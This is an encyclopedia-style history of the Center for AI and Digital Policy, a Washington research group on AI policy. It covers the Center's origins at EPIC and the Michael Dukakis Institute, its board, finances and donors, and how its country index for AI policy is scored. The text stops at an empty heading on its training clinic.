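# The Center for AI and Digital Policy: founding and institutional history

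## How did the Center begin?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, or the Center) is a research and advocacy group in Washington that rates countries' AI policies, trains people in AI policy and presses governments for binding rules on AI. Its founder, the privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg, is still its executive director, according to the Center's *Team* page.

Rotenberg started the Center in July 2020 inside the Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston policy institute that already had plans for governing AI. Less than three months earlier, he had left the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Washington privacy group he co-founded in 1994. The Center's standards and many of its early people came from his years at EPIC, while its two founding tasks came largely from the Dukakis Institute.

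### Rotenberg's AI work at EPIC

In October 2018 the Public Voice, a civil society coalition that EPIC had set up in the 1990s, released the Universal Guidelines for AI at the annual conference of the world's data protection commissioners in Brussels. Rotenberg helped draft them, as did Lorraine Kisselburgh, a Purdue University technology scholar who was then in residence at EPIC and now chairs the Center.

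The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has twelve provisions: two rights, eight duties and two prohibitions. The rights entitle individuals to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them, including the factors and logic behind it, and to have a human make the final determination. In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice conceded that both rights have practical limits. A person may be unable to interpret a particular decision, so the institution's task is to make sure that an explanation is possible. A self-driving car cannot wait for someone to approve each manoeuvre, so in that case the right to a human determination is limited to a human assessment of the outcome after the system fails.

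The duties fall on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI systems. They must:

- tell the public who is responsible for a system;
- keep unfair bias and impermissible discrimination out of its decisions;
- deploy it only after an adequate evaluation of its purpose, benefits and risks, and answer for its decisions;
- ensure that its decisions are accurate, reliable and valid;
- establish where its data came from, and that the data are good and relevant;
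- assess the risks to public safety if it controls physical devices, and put safety controls in place;
- secure it against cyberattack;
- terminate it if human control of it is no longer possible.

According to the memorandum, a project should not go ahead if the evaluation reveals substantial risks. The drafters were vaguer about fairness. They wrote that all automated systems reflect some bias and that there is "no simple answer" to the question of which bias is impermissible.

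The prohibitions bar institutions from running secret profiling systems and national governments from keeping a "general-purpose score" on their citizens or residents. The drafters limited the scoring ban to governments because they thought that competition and regulation might restrain a private score, but that nothing would counterbalance a state one.

The duty to terminate is the provision closest to later worries about losing control of AI, and its wording changed before release. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) reproduces a draft that required an institution to shut down a system "if it will lose control" of it. The final version requires shutdown after control has already been lost, when it is hardest to carry out. The drafters also narrowed the scoring ban from any national score to a general-purpose one and added the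 requirement to evaluate a system before deployment.

EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reported that more than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the Guidelines, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science and BEUC, the European consumer federation. Amnesty International and Access Now had applied human rights law to machine learning a few months earlier, in the Toronto Declaration. The memorandum lists that declaration among its references, so EPIC was generous in calling the Guidelines the first human rights framework for AI.

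The Guidelines were not binding, so Rotenberg took them to people who could make rules. Within days of their release, EPIC submitted them to the US National Science Foundation for the government's AI strategic plan (EPIC, 2018). In November he asked member countries of the OECD, a Paris-based organization of mostly rich democracies, to endorse them (EPIC, 2018). The following March he urged the OECD to adopt a bold framework of its own. By then, more than 250 experts and 60 associations had endorsed the Guidelines, according to EPIC (2019).

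Rotenberg also worked within the OECD, which lists him as a member of its expert group on AI, in a seat for the civil society advisory council. The group did preparatory work for the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which the G20 took up that June. These legally non-binding principles cover inclusive growth, human values and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The American Law Institute's *Marc Rotenberg*, a member profile, says he "helped draft" them. That is plausible, but the OECD lists 55 members, including government officials and staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, so it is hard to judge how much of the text was his. The OECD did not adopt the Guidelines' outright bans. Michael Dukakis, the former Massachusetts governor who chaired the Institute, later presented the Guidelines as an attempt to push the OECD and its members further, towards "red lines".

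Two more EPIC projects contributed to the Center. One was the *AI Policy Sourcebook*, a collection of official frameworks, professional codes and national AI initiatives that EPIC published in September 2019 (EPIC, 2019). EPIC printed an endorsement from Paul Nemitz, a European Commission adviser, that described the contents as "A lot of interesting prose. No binding law." The book later moved to the Center with its editor, and the version published under the Center's name includes the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI treaty (Rotenberg and Kyriakides, 2025).

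The other project was a campaign against face surveillance. In its *Declaration* (2019), released in Tirana, The Public Voice coalition urged countries to suspend further deployment of facial recognition for mass surveillance. It also asked them to review existing systems, destroy unlawfully obtained data, research bias and other risks, and set legal rules before deploying any more. Rotenberg presented the text to the privacy commissioners. EPIC's *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019) reports that more than 60 organisations supported it, and EPIC's later campaign page, *Ban Face Surveillance*, gives a figure of over ninety. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed it and told his readers to do the same in *Public Voice Launches Petition for an International Moratorium on Using Facial Recognition* (2019). He doubted that countries would "magically adopt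 this moratorium" but thought it important to register dissent.

### The Boston side

Dukakis, the Democratic candidate for US president in 1988, had been building a policy network since leaving office. According to the Boston Global Forum's *Governor Michael Dukakis*, he co-founded the Forum in December 2012 with the Harvard professors Thomas Patterson and John Quelch and with Nguyen Anh Tuan, a Vietnamese internet entrepreneur who became its chief executive. The Forum convenes political leaders and scholars. The Michael Dukakis Institute grew out of the same circle. Its *History and Mission* traces the institute to an informal gathering at Dukakis's home in September 2015, followed by an official launch at Harvard two years later. Dukakis chaired the institute and Nguyen directed it. The board included Patterson, the MIT political scientist Nazli Choucri, the Harvard psychiatrist David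 Silbersweig and John Savage.

In November 2017 the Institute set up the AI World Society. *The BGF-G7 Summit Report* (Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues, 2018) defined it as "a set of values, ideas, concepts and protocols for standards and norms". In practice, the Institute used the name for its proposals. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* (2018) introduced one of these, a seven-layer model for AI in society with ethics at the bottom and public services and applications at the top.

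Rotenberg joined this effort while he was still running EPIC. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Marc Rotenberg* page lists him, under his EPIC title, as a member of the AI World Society's Standards and Practice Committee. He was a member by October 2018, when the Institute placed the Universal Guidelines in the first layer of its model. The Institute's *Announcing AIWS Standards and Practice Committee Newest Members* says the committee's remit included a report on how far governments, companies and others respected codes of ethics. So well before the Center existed, the Institute had the idea of grading governments on AI, and Rotenberg sat on the committee responsible for it.

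### Departure and launch

On 21 April 2020 EPIC's board announced Rotenberg's departure. Its chair, Anita Allen, praised his work and said that "the time has come for new leadership" (EPIC, 2020). The Benton Institute's *Employees say Marc Rotenberg put their health at risk*, which summarises a press investigation, describes an "uprising" in a staff of about a dozen over his conduct at the office early in the pandemic, for which he had apologised. That December, Rotenberg wrote that "leaving EPIC was not in the plan" in the preface to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020).

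In the same preface, he credited Nguyen with bringing him to the Institute. On 1 July 2020, the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) announced that he would direct a new "Center on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy" to promote a Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance and assess countries' practices on AI and digital policy.

The Center was announced at an online conference whose theme was China. The agenda in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance Conference* (2020) gave the announcement five minutes near the end. Most of the morning went to panels on alliances and supply chains, and the main guests were leaders of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a month-old group of legislators. In the Boston Global Forum's *Concept Notes for the Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance Conference* (2020), the organisers blamed the pandemic partly on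 the secrecy of China's leaders and called for an economic strategy independent of the country. They also asked how someone might build a system for monitoring governments and businesses on "digital democracy", a question that the Center's task of assessing countries answered at least in part.

The Michael Dukakis Institute's *For discussion at the Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance Conference* described the proposed Alliance as a body that would create and enforce international laws. Governments would run an executive board, companies would run an industry board, and civil society would act as a kind of congress. National courts would join a judicial system supported by AI. The first group of members would be the United States, Japan, six other large democracies and the European Union, and 27 more countries would make up two further groups.

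### The Social Contract before and after Rotenberg

Both tasks trace back to a manifesto that predates the Center. On 5 May, Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues (2020) set out in *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* what individuals, governments, businesses, civil society and even "AI assistants" should owe one another. The seven authors, who did not include Rotenberg, called for the Alliance as a "global power to enforce" the contract, and for a system to monitor and evaluate governments, companies and individuals.

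A revised version of AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020) followed on 9 September. Six of the seven May authors signed it. The new signatories were the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, former leaders of Latvia and of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Rotenberg, who signed for CAIDP.

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | AI must serve human rights such as dignity and privacy | Adds the rule of law |
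| Individual rights | Privacy, control of one's data, internet access, education, political participation | Adds due process, fair trial and a remedy for injustice |
| Standards for governments | Honesty, transparency, accountability | Adds fairness |
| Data | Individuals manage their data, alone or collectively | Adds community control and data cooperatives |
| United Nations | International standards for AI, a convention and an agency | Specifies human rights standards; keeps the convention and agency |
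| Democratic Alliance | Names eight first members | Names none; asks all governments to promote it |
| Monitoring | Governments, companies and individuals | Same |

The legal additions (rule of law, due process, fairness, human rights standards) are the kind a lawyer with Rotenberg's record would ask for. But nobody marked who wrote what, and other additions suggest different contributors. Data cooperatives, for example, were a research interest of Alex Pentland, an MIT computer scientist who worked on both versions. The structure barely changed. The five groups of stakeholders, the Alliance, the code of ethics, the UN convention and a "Supply Chain 2020" of compliant countries and companies all carried over from the May version, often in the same sentences.

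Some of the provisions that carried over are in tension with Rotenberg's earlier work. Under both versions, individuals would be evaluated by their contribution to common norms, and governments would reward good work for society with a form of value that people could exchange for money or goods. The Universal Guidelines ban general-purpose scores by national governments. The contract does not directly contradict this ban, because it does not specify who would run the evaluation or whether it would yield a single score, but a reader of the Guidelines would have expected a safeguard. The signatories did not add one, nor did they adopt the duty to terminate an uncontrollable system. The text suggests that Rotenberg joined a programme others had already designed and that he influenced at most its legal details.

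### What became of the two tasks

The Alliance never became the enforcing body of states that its planners had described. A week after the September version came out, the Forum and Club de Madrid, an association of former heads of government, held a three-day online meeting on it. Rotenberg moderated a session on policy frameworks. Club de Madrid's report of the meeting, *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020), still describes the Alliance as something to promote. Dukakis called it "forthcoming" in December. The Center seems to have done little for the Alliance in public, since its month-by-month review of the year, *2020*, has no entry on it.

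It re-emerged in 2021 as the Global Alliance for Digital Governance. The Boston Global Forum's *Global Alliance for Digital Governance* page dates the alliance to a meeting with Club de Madrid on 7–9 September of that year. The Forum's *Global Alliance for Digital Governance official launched and discussed* (2021) traces it to the Social Contract and the July 2020 conference, but stresses that it was "not an organization". It was a network for sharing resources, open to governments, companies, thinkers and artists. The Forum named eleven coordinators "and others", including Dukakis, Nguyen, Choucri, Patterson and Pentland. Rotenberg was not on the list; the Center separated from the Institute that same year. The coordinators also wanted their own monitor. At a July meeting recorded in the Forum's *Meeting of key coordinators of the Global Alliance for Digital Governance* (2021), they decided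 to build a system to flag violations of the Social Contract by governments and large organisations.

The assessment of countries fared much better, and Rotenberg contributed more to it himself. The Forum had a claim to the idea, since Patterson, not Rotenberg, announced at the September 2020 meeting that the Forum was creating an annual "AI Ethics Index" of countries' policies and practices. But Rotenberg had a model far older than the AI World Society. In his preface he recalled *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey that a few privacy advocates had begun almost thirty years before, building on a single question about privacy in the US State Department's annual human rights reports. The first edition was a couple of dozen hand-stapled pages. By 2006 the survey exceeded 1,100 pages and had several hundred contributing experts. It eventually included ratings and rankings of countries.

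He staffed the new project largely from his own circles. Its 23-person research team included Kisselburgh, two former OECD officials, and two members of the OECD expert group: Wonki Min, the South Korean official who had chaired it, and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum. Rebecca Leeper came from the AI World Society. Nobody from the Institute's founding board was on the team. The team's initial standards were the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The report's subtitle, *The AI Social Contract Index*, came from the Social Contract.

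They released this first edition on 12 December 2020, just over five months after the launch. Rotenberg wrote that all of them were volunteers and that he had "nothing to offer other than the possibility of interesting research and a meaningful outcome".

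## How did it become an independent nonprofit, and who runs and funds it?

The Center separated from the Michael Dukakis Institute in 2021, probably between March and December. It is now a Washington charity, legally named "Caidp", with a board of fourteen and a small staff. Its income in 2024 was about $924,000, more than three times the 2022 figure. Most of the money it has raised came from a few large donors.

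### Leaving the Institute

At the start of 2021 the two organisations still shared leaders, events and an address for donations. In its winter 2021 newsletter, which covers events up to 26 February, the Center called itself a project of the Institute (CAIDP, 2022). It asked supporters to send donations to the Institute in Boston, marked "for the CAIDP". Nguyen Anh Tuan, the Institute's director, signed the newsletter as one of the Center's five senior managers, and the newsletter named Dukakis as a member of the team.

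The Center presented itself to outsiders in the same way. It applied to observe the Council of Europe's expert committee on AI as the Center "of the Michael Dukakis Institute", and became an observer on 26 February. On 2 March Politico quoted Rotenberg as director of the Center "at the Michael Dukakis Institute". The Boston Global Forum's *Michael Dukakis Institute on Politico about Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints the passage.

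The next firm date is 20 December 2021, more than nine months later, when CAIDP says it received federal tax exemption. CAIDP gives Washington as its place of incorporation but does not give the date. Its tax return for 2024, available on Siviq, a website that republishes charity filings, lists only the year of formation, 2021. The Center had to exist as a legal body before it could apply for exemption, so it must have incorporated before 20 December. It may have done so before it actually separated from the Institute, while still working under the Institute's name.

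Neither organisation seems to have explained the split publicly. One clear benefit was that the Center could now raise money in its own name. By spring 2022, its newsletter listed a dozen "key partners" and projects, including UNESCO and the American Bar Association's rule of law programme. The list did not include the Institute or the Boston Global Forum, which suggests that the working relationship had ended along with the legal one.

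This history explains why sources give two different founding dates for the Center, both of them correct. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, gives July 2020, when the Center began as a project. ICANNWiki's *Center for AI and Digital Policy* gives 2021, when it became a corporation.

The Center is exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, it may not campaign for or against candidates and may do only a limited amount of lobbying. In its 2024 return, the Center reported no lobbying, though it listed the US Congress and the European Parliament among the bodies it had advised. Both entries can be right, because tax law defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, which excludes comments to a regulatory agency and nonpartisan analysis. Still, a group that presses for binding rules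 has to watch for when its advice becomes lobbying.

### Rotenberg and Hickok

Rotenberg has led the Center throughout, under several titles. He started as director and was "Executive Director" by the winter 2021 newsletter. The return for 2022, republished by Intellispect, lists him as president. By autumn 2023 he was executive director again, according to CAIDP (2023), and he has kept that title since. InfluenceWatch and ICANNWiki still call him president, probably because they relied on older material. The 2024 return also lists him as chair, principal officer and keeper of the books. Kisselburgh has since become chair.

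Merve Hickok, who founded the AI ethics website AIethicist.org and lectured on data ethics at the University of Michigan, rose faster. She was the Center's senior researcher in early 2021. The 2022 return lists her as chair of the board, working ten hours a week for $12,000 a year. A biography that CAIDP supplied to Congress in March 2023 lists her as chair and research director. By autumn 2024 she was president and research director, according to CAIDP's *Fall 2024 Research Group* (2024), and the return for that year shows her working full time. CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* (2026) lists her as president and policy director.

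She and Rotenberg now run the Center together. In 2024 she earned $79,000 and he earned $76,500. The board told the tax authorities that it had reviewed job descriptions and qualifications, and that the salaries were at or below the market rate.

### From volunteers to a board

Most of the first directors were volunteers who had produced the 2020 Index. Seven members of that research team later joined the board: Hickok, Kisselburgh, Wonki Min, Pablo Molina, Cristos Velasco, Larissa Zutter and Karine Caunes, a scholar of European law. Min and Velasco served from 2021 to 2023 and Caunes from 2021 to 2024. The other four are still directors, and Molina is treasurer. None of the Institute's founding board members appears on any of the Center's lists of directors, so the people who took the Center out of the Institute were mostly Rotenberg's own recruits.

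The board grew quickly after that. The 2022 return, as Intellispect has it, lists six directors, though by the Center's own dates Min and Velasco were serving as well. The 2024 return lists fourteen. There are fourteen today, several of whom are much better known than the original volunteers:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and is a prominent voice on the risk of losing control of it.
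- Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe.
- Gabriela Ramos was the senior UNESCO official responsible for its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the Center monitors.
- Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth movement for AI regulation, as a teenager.
- Ursula Pachl, the board's secretary, was deputy head of the European consumer federation BEUC.

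The remaining directors are Almudena Arpón de Mendívil, a Spanish lawyer who has led the International Bar Association; Ivan Fong, a former general counsel of the US Department of Homeland Security; Doaa Abu-Alyounes; and Len Kennedy. Bradford and Ramos joined after the 2024 return. Two directors named in that return, Maria Murphy and Sushma Raman, have left the board. Raman now works for the Center as a fundraising consultant. The Center's list of former directors is incomplete because it omits Murphy.

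According to CAIDP, the board is responsible for both governance and management, but the unpaid directors can do little of the daily management. The 2024 return lists each of them at three hours a week, compared with forty each for Hickok and Rotenberg. It lists twelve of the fourteen directors as independent, all except the two who are salaried. The Center has no members who could elect or remove directors.

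### Staff and the Brussels office

The Center had two employees in 2022 and four in 2024. Its website now lists fourteen people as staff, including Hickok and Rotenberg, but some of them are probably not employees. Five of the fourteen are teaching fellows, who help run the Center's training course, the AI Policy Clinic. In 2024 the Center recorded $120,780 for fellowships and $32,179 for instructors as fees for services, separately from salaries.

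Some of the staff first trained at the Center. Christabel Randolph, a Bangladeshi lawyer with a master's degree from Georgetown, already held the Center's advanced certificate when she appeared on its autumn 2023 team. A year later she was associate director and coordinator of its legal group. The return for 2024 reports zero volunteers, which is odd because the Center's trainees research its main report.

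A European branch, CAIDP Europe, followed. Its *Upcoming events* page advertised a launch on 21 May 2024 at an international conference on privacy and data protection. Its *About us* page describes a separate nonprofit, incorporated in Brussels and accountable to its own supervisory board. Most of its support comes from foundations, individuals and, during the launch phase, the Center. Caunes left the Center's board in 2024. CAIDP Europe's profile page, *Karine Caunes*, lists her as the Center's global program director and the person in charge of the Index.

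The Center reported in its 2024 return that it had "opened an office in Brussels" at a cost of $52,604, and it recorded $100,000 of revenue for the project. But on the same form it answered no when asked whether it had an office abroad or any related organisations. Those answers make sense if CAIDP Europe is legally independent, but in that case the Center helped to start a sister organisation rather than opening its own office.

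### Income and spending

US charities report their finances each year on a public tax return called Form 990. The Center's returns show rapid growth from a very small base.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Total assets at year end | Rotenberg's pay | Hickok's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $114,726 | about $49,000 | — | — | — |
| 2022 | $258,841 | $198,250 | $150,310 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
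| 2023 | $714,133 | $409,308 | $439,035 | about $55,000 | — |
| 2024 | $924,220 | $552,163 | $848,628 | $76,500 | $79,000 |

The 2022 figures come from Intellispect and most of the others from Siviq, since the 2024 return also has totals for 2023 and contributions back to 2021. The executive director's 2023 salary comes from Lucido's *Center for AI and Digital Policy*, which wrongly shows no spending that year. Spending in 2021 is an inference. The Center ended 2022 with net assets of $126,291 after a surplus of $60,591, so it must have started that year with about $65,700 of the $114,726 it had raised.

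Revenue nearly tripled in 2023, the largest increase in the series. Spending rose more slowly, and the Center saved about 40 percent of its 2024 income. It ended that year with $803,173 in net assets, enough to cover almost a year and a half of spending at the 2024 rate, although $200,000 of that was grants and pledges that donors had not yet paid.

Staff costs were $258,028, nearly half of the 2024 budget. Fellowships were the next largest item. The Center classed 86 percent of its spending as programme work and spent $22,061 on fundraising.

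### Donors

Almost all of the Center's revenue comes from gifts. The foundations on its donor list include Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Heising-Simons, Minderoo, Omidyar Network, Patrick J. McGovern and the Fund for Constitutional Government. The individual donors include the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the communications scholar Oscar Gandy, the California privacy campaigner Alastair Mactaggart, and Bruce Schneier, who had backed Rotenberg's campaign against face surveillance. Two directors, Fong and Kennedy, have also given money, as has the estate of Charles S. Rotenberg.

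No company appears on the Center's donor list, but some of the money comes from the technology fortunes of Craig Newmark, who founded Craigslist, and Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay. The list is selective, since the Center introduces it with the words "Donors Include", and two of the entries are anonymous.

The Center does not publish what each donor gave. Granted's *Caidp*, a page that draws on foundations' tax filings, lists amounts for two donors. The Planet Heritage Foundation, whose president is Addison Fischer, gave $25,000 in 2021 for public education on AI policy. Granted also shows two $50,000 gifts from the foundation in 2022. If these are separate gifts rather than a duplicate entry, the foundation supplied more than a third of the Center's income that year. Heising-Simons gave $100,000 for general support in 2024, about a ninth of that year's contributions.

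The 2024 return gives a better idea of how much the Center depends on large donors. To decide whether a charity has broad public support, the tax authorities add up several years of gifts and exclude whatever a single private donor gave above 2 percent of the charity's total support. For the Center, that limit was about $40,000 from 2021 to 2024. It raised $1.98 million in that period, of which $1.42 million was excluded. So at least 72 percent of the money came from donors who each gave more than $40,000, and there were at most thirteen of them.

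By the same measure, public support made up about 28 percent of the Center's total support. A charity normally needs a third to avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, although one with at least 10 percent can also avoid them by showing that it seeks and attracts public support in other ways. The test doesn't apply during a charity's first five years, which ended with 2025 for the Center, formed as a corporation in 2021. The Center therefore has a legal as well as a financial reason to find more donors.

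CAIDP has apparently sought money from people concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its website menu includes a page called "SFF Application", probably a reference to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund directs grants for work on such risks, and much of the money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund is not on CAIDP's donor list, so a grant is unlikely, but it is possible because some donors are anonymous.

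### Outside checks

The Center's finances have had little independent scrutiny. An outside accountant compiled or reviewed its 2024 accounts but did not audit them. The directors reviewed and changed the tax return before approving it. They also sign a conflict-of-interest statement every year.

CAIDP has held a platinum seal from Candid, a service that collects information on nonprofits, every year since 2023. Candid awards its seals for the information a nonprofit discloses, not for an assessment of its work, but CAIDP's donation page says the seal places it in the "top tier of nonprofits nationwide". Charity Navigator's *Caidp* gives the Center full marks for its financial statements and for having no material diversion of assets. It gives zero on two other items because the Center has no policy on keeping records and does not post its tax return on its website.

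## How does the Center rate countries and train people?

The Center rates a country by asking twelve questions about its AI policy and awarding a point, half a point or nothing for each answer. Trainees in its AI Policy Clinic, a free semester-long course, do most of the research. The first edition of the Index, in December 2020, covered 30 countries. The 2026 edition covers 90 in three volumes.

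### Making the first Index

Rotenberg's volunteers did the research for the AI Social Contract Index in late 2020, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, though the Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020) described a "year-long assessment". The team met every week to review draft country reports and revised the questions along the way.

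In slides about the results, Rotenberg counted more than 100,000 words, over 1,000 footnotes and 25 outside reviewers. The reviewers included Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in facial recognition, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Others were closer to the project. Choucri had co-written the Social Contract, Marcel Zutter came from the Boston Global Forum, and Cristos Velasco was also on the research team.

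The approach came from the *Privacy and Human Rights* surveys, which started from norms that governments had already accepted, drew on assessments by established bodies, and documented the findings. The early surveys left readers to judge each country for themselves, but the Index ranked countries from the start.

The team chose the 25 largest economies and five other countries it considered "high-impact". Based on the size of their economies, the five were probably Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore. The researchers assessed only governments, not companies. They preferred documents in English and sometimes used machine translation for the rest.

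### Scoring the United States

Each "yes" earned one point, each "partly" half a point, and each "no" or "unclear" nothing. All twelve questions had equal weight, so the maximum was 12. The table shows how the United States got 7.5.

| Question | What earned a full point | US answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | Endorsement, directly or through the G20 | Yes | 1 |
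| 2. Implementing them? | Full implementation (no country qualified) | Partly | 0.5 |
| 3. Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Endorsement | Yes | 1 |
| 4. Implementing it? | Wide recognition for defending human rights | Yes | 1 |
| 5. Meaningful public participation in AI policy? | Good opportunities to take part | Partly | 0.5 |
| 6. Policy documents readily available? | Complete, accurate, accessible material | Yes | 1 |
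| 7. Independent oversight of AI? | A broad, working mechanism | Partly | 0.5 |
| 8. Fairness, accountability, transparency, rule of law and fundamental rights in the national AI policy? | Explicit endorsement of all five | Yes | 1 |
| 9. Legal right to algorithmic transparency? | Coverage by EU data protection law or the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention | Partly | 0.5 |
| 10. Supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | Nothing (no full point available) | Partly | 0.5 |
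| 11. Supported the Social Contract? | Nothing (no full point available) | No | 0 |
| 12. Data protection agency sponsored two international resolutions on AI? | Sponsorship of both | No | 0 |

Each score comes with a written evaluation, which does not follow the questions exactly but probably explains several of the half points. On participation, the White House had set up a process for public comment on agencies' AI rules, while the National Security Commission on AI had resisted public involvement. On oversight, the United States had no federal privacy agency, and the Federal Trade Commission had not acted on several complaints about commercial AI.

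The full point for access to documents is harder to explain. The evaluation calls US policymaking opaque. Question 6 asks whether a public agency or a private company hosts the documents, and according to a footnote, the commission kept its interim report on Google Drive.

The Center then sorted the countries into five tiers, with the median in the middle tier, so a country's tier depended partly on other countries' scores. The United States tied for eleventh, in Tier III. Germany was alone in Tier I with 10.5, the highest score possible in practice because questions 2, 10 and 11 could yield only half a point each. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAIDP Publishes "Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values"* credited Germany's public participation, strong data protection and several independent agencies working on AI.

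Some of the arithmetic is wrong. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, not the printed 9.0, and Russia's to 6.0, not 5.0. Correcting Russia's total would lift it from Tier IV to Tier III, level with Israel and Singapore. Poland and Turkey each have one score in the grid of answers and a different one in the ranking.

### Promises and practice

In the preface, Rotenberg admitted the main difficulty: "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." On the question about implementing the OECD AI Principles, 29 of the 30 countries got half a point, including four that had never endorsed them. Kazakhstan got nothing, but it would have come last anyway, so the question did not affect any country's rank.

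On question 8, countries earned points for the wording of their strategies. China, Russia and Turkey got full points, Belgium and Sweden got half, and Estonia got none. On algorithmic transparency, a country covered by a law granting that right got a full point, whether or not anyone could use the right in practice. The Center said it would look into practical use in a later review.

Other answers relied heavily on judgement. The difference between "yes" and "partly" on public participation depended on the "quality" of the opportunity, with no stated threshold. Rwanda got the full point for implementing the Universal Declaration, though human rights groups have long accused its government of repression.

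Questions 10 and 11 measured agreement with the Universal Guidelines, which Rotenberg had helped draft, and the Social Contract, which he had signed. Governments had no formal way to endorse either one, so the researchers looked for policies that reflected similar principles. A country could therefore lose up to one point, a twelfth of the nominal maximum, for not sharing the Center's views.

### From 30 countries to 90

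The figures for every edition are the Center's own. The 2026 figures come from a talk by Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*.

| Published | Label | Countries | Contributors | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2020 | 2020 | 30 | 23 researchers | Germany |
| 21 February 2022 | 2021 | 50 | over 100 | Canada, Germany, Italy, Korea |
| 10 April 2023 | 2022 | 75 | over 200 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia |
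| 4 April 2024 | 2023 | 80 | over 500 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia, Slovenia, Netherlands |
| 3 April 2025 | 2025 | 80 | over 1,000 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, UK |
| By 13 April 2026 | 2026 | 90 | 1,483 | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, UK |

The Center for AI and Digital Policy says it named each edition after the year covered until 2024, and has used the year of publication since 2025. As a result, no edition is labeled 2024, though the edition published that April covered 2023 and the next covered 2024. The switch also explains why sources disagree about which edition was the first to cover 75 countries, which was the one published in April 2023. The Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) has 2022 on its cover, but a heading inside calls it "The 2023 Edition".

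The reports have also become very long. The 2025 edition had almost 1,500 pages and more than 7,000 footnotes, and the 2026 edition has 1,739 pages and 8,546 footnotes.

The Center kept twelve questions but changed some of them. In the edition published in 2023, it began scoring countries on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and it tied the human rights answer to Freedom House's categories of free, partly free and not free. That removed some of the researchers' discretion. By 2026, the UNESCO recommendation and the Council of Europe AI treaty had replaced the Social Contract and the Universal Guidelines. The treaty is a better test because anyone can check whether a government has signed it, although the Center had campaigned for it too.

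Another change made the scoring worse. The 2023 publication gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea top marks for implementing the OECD AI Principles because they had been "central to the development and implementation" of the principles. Helping to write principles is poor evidence that a country follows them at home. Three of the four were among the leaders that year.

Canada has been in the leading group in every edition since 2022, although it has no general AI law. Rotenberg's slides list its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among its strengths and mark it "in progress". According to a later slide, the bill failed in 2024 and Canada's rank reflects "existing strengths". Rotenberg also said that a country that excludes civil society cannot reach Tier I. Under the 2020 rules, such a country would have lost one of twelve points, so either the Center has added a rule or he overstated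 the effect.

The United States is back in Tier III, where it started. Rotenberg called this a significant downgrade and blamed the Trump administration's retreat from international commitments and its repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. Whitford (2026) suggested in *States help buoy US’s ranking in global AI policy index* that state laws may have kept the country from falling further.

In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, the Center's editors Yoder and Randolph (2025) found near-global agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness but named implementation and enforcement as the main challenges. They cited countries that had completed the UNESCO recommendation's readiness assessment as evidence of progress on the recommendation. Completing the assessment is only an early step, because it identifies what a country still has to do.

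They also reported that 64 percent of the countries with meaningful AI policies are in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Oceania, contrary to the assumption that Europe and North America are ahead. But CAIDP Europe counts 24 European countries among the 80 in the Index, so those five regions make up about two thirds of the sample. The 64 percent mostly reflects which countries the Center chose to study.

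*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a rival survey of 135 countries by the Global Center on AI Governance, supports the Center for AI and Digital Policy's broader finding. It concludes that laws and commitments are spreading faster than the institutions needed to enforce them.

### Reception

Much of the published praise for the Index comes from people with ties to the Center. Wonki Min, who worked on the first edition and later sat on the board, endorsed two other editions. Gabriela Ramos endorsed the 2024 publication while at UNESCO and has since become a director of the Center. The World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP’s AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022) discloses that the Forum's director, Pam Dixon, contributed to the report. The Social Science Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index* (2022)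 lists the same edition in a research database but reproduces the Center's press release and offers no assessment.

The Center itself has disclosed some criticism from reviewers of the edition published in 2023, who wanted a more detailed treatment of human rights and more on the use of AI in immigration and criminal justice. The Center promised to cover these subjects in the next edition. Its summary of that next edition mentions a finer score for the UNESCO recommendation and a new resolution on generative AI, but none of the subjects the reviewers raised.

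### The AI Policy Clinic

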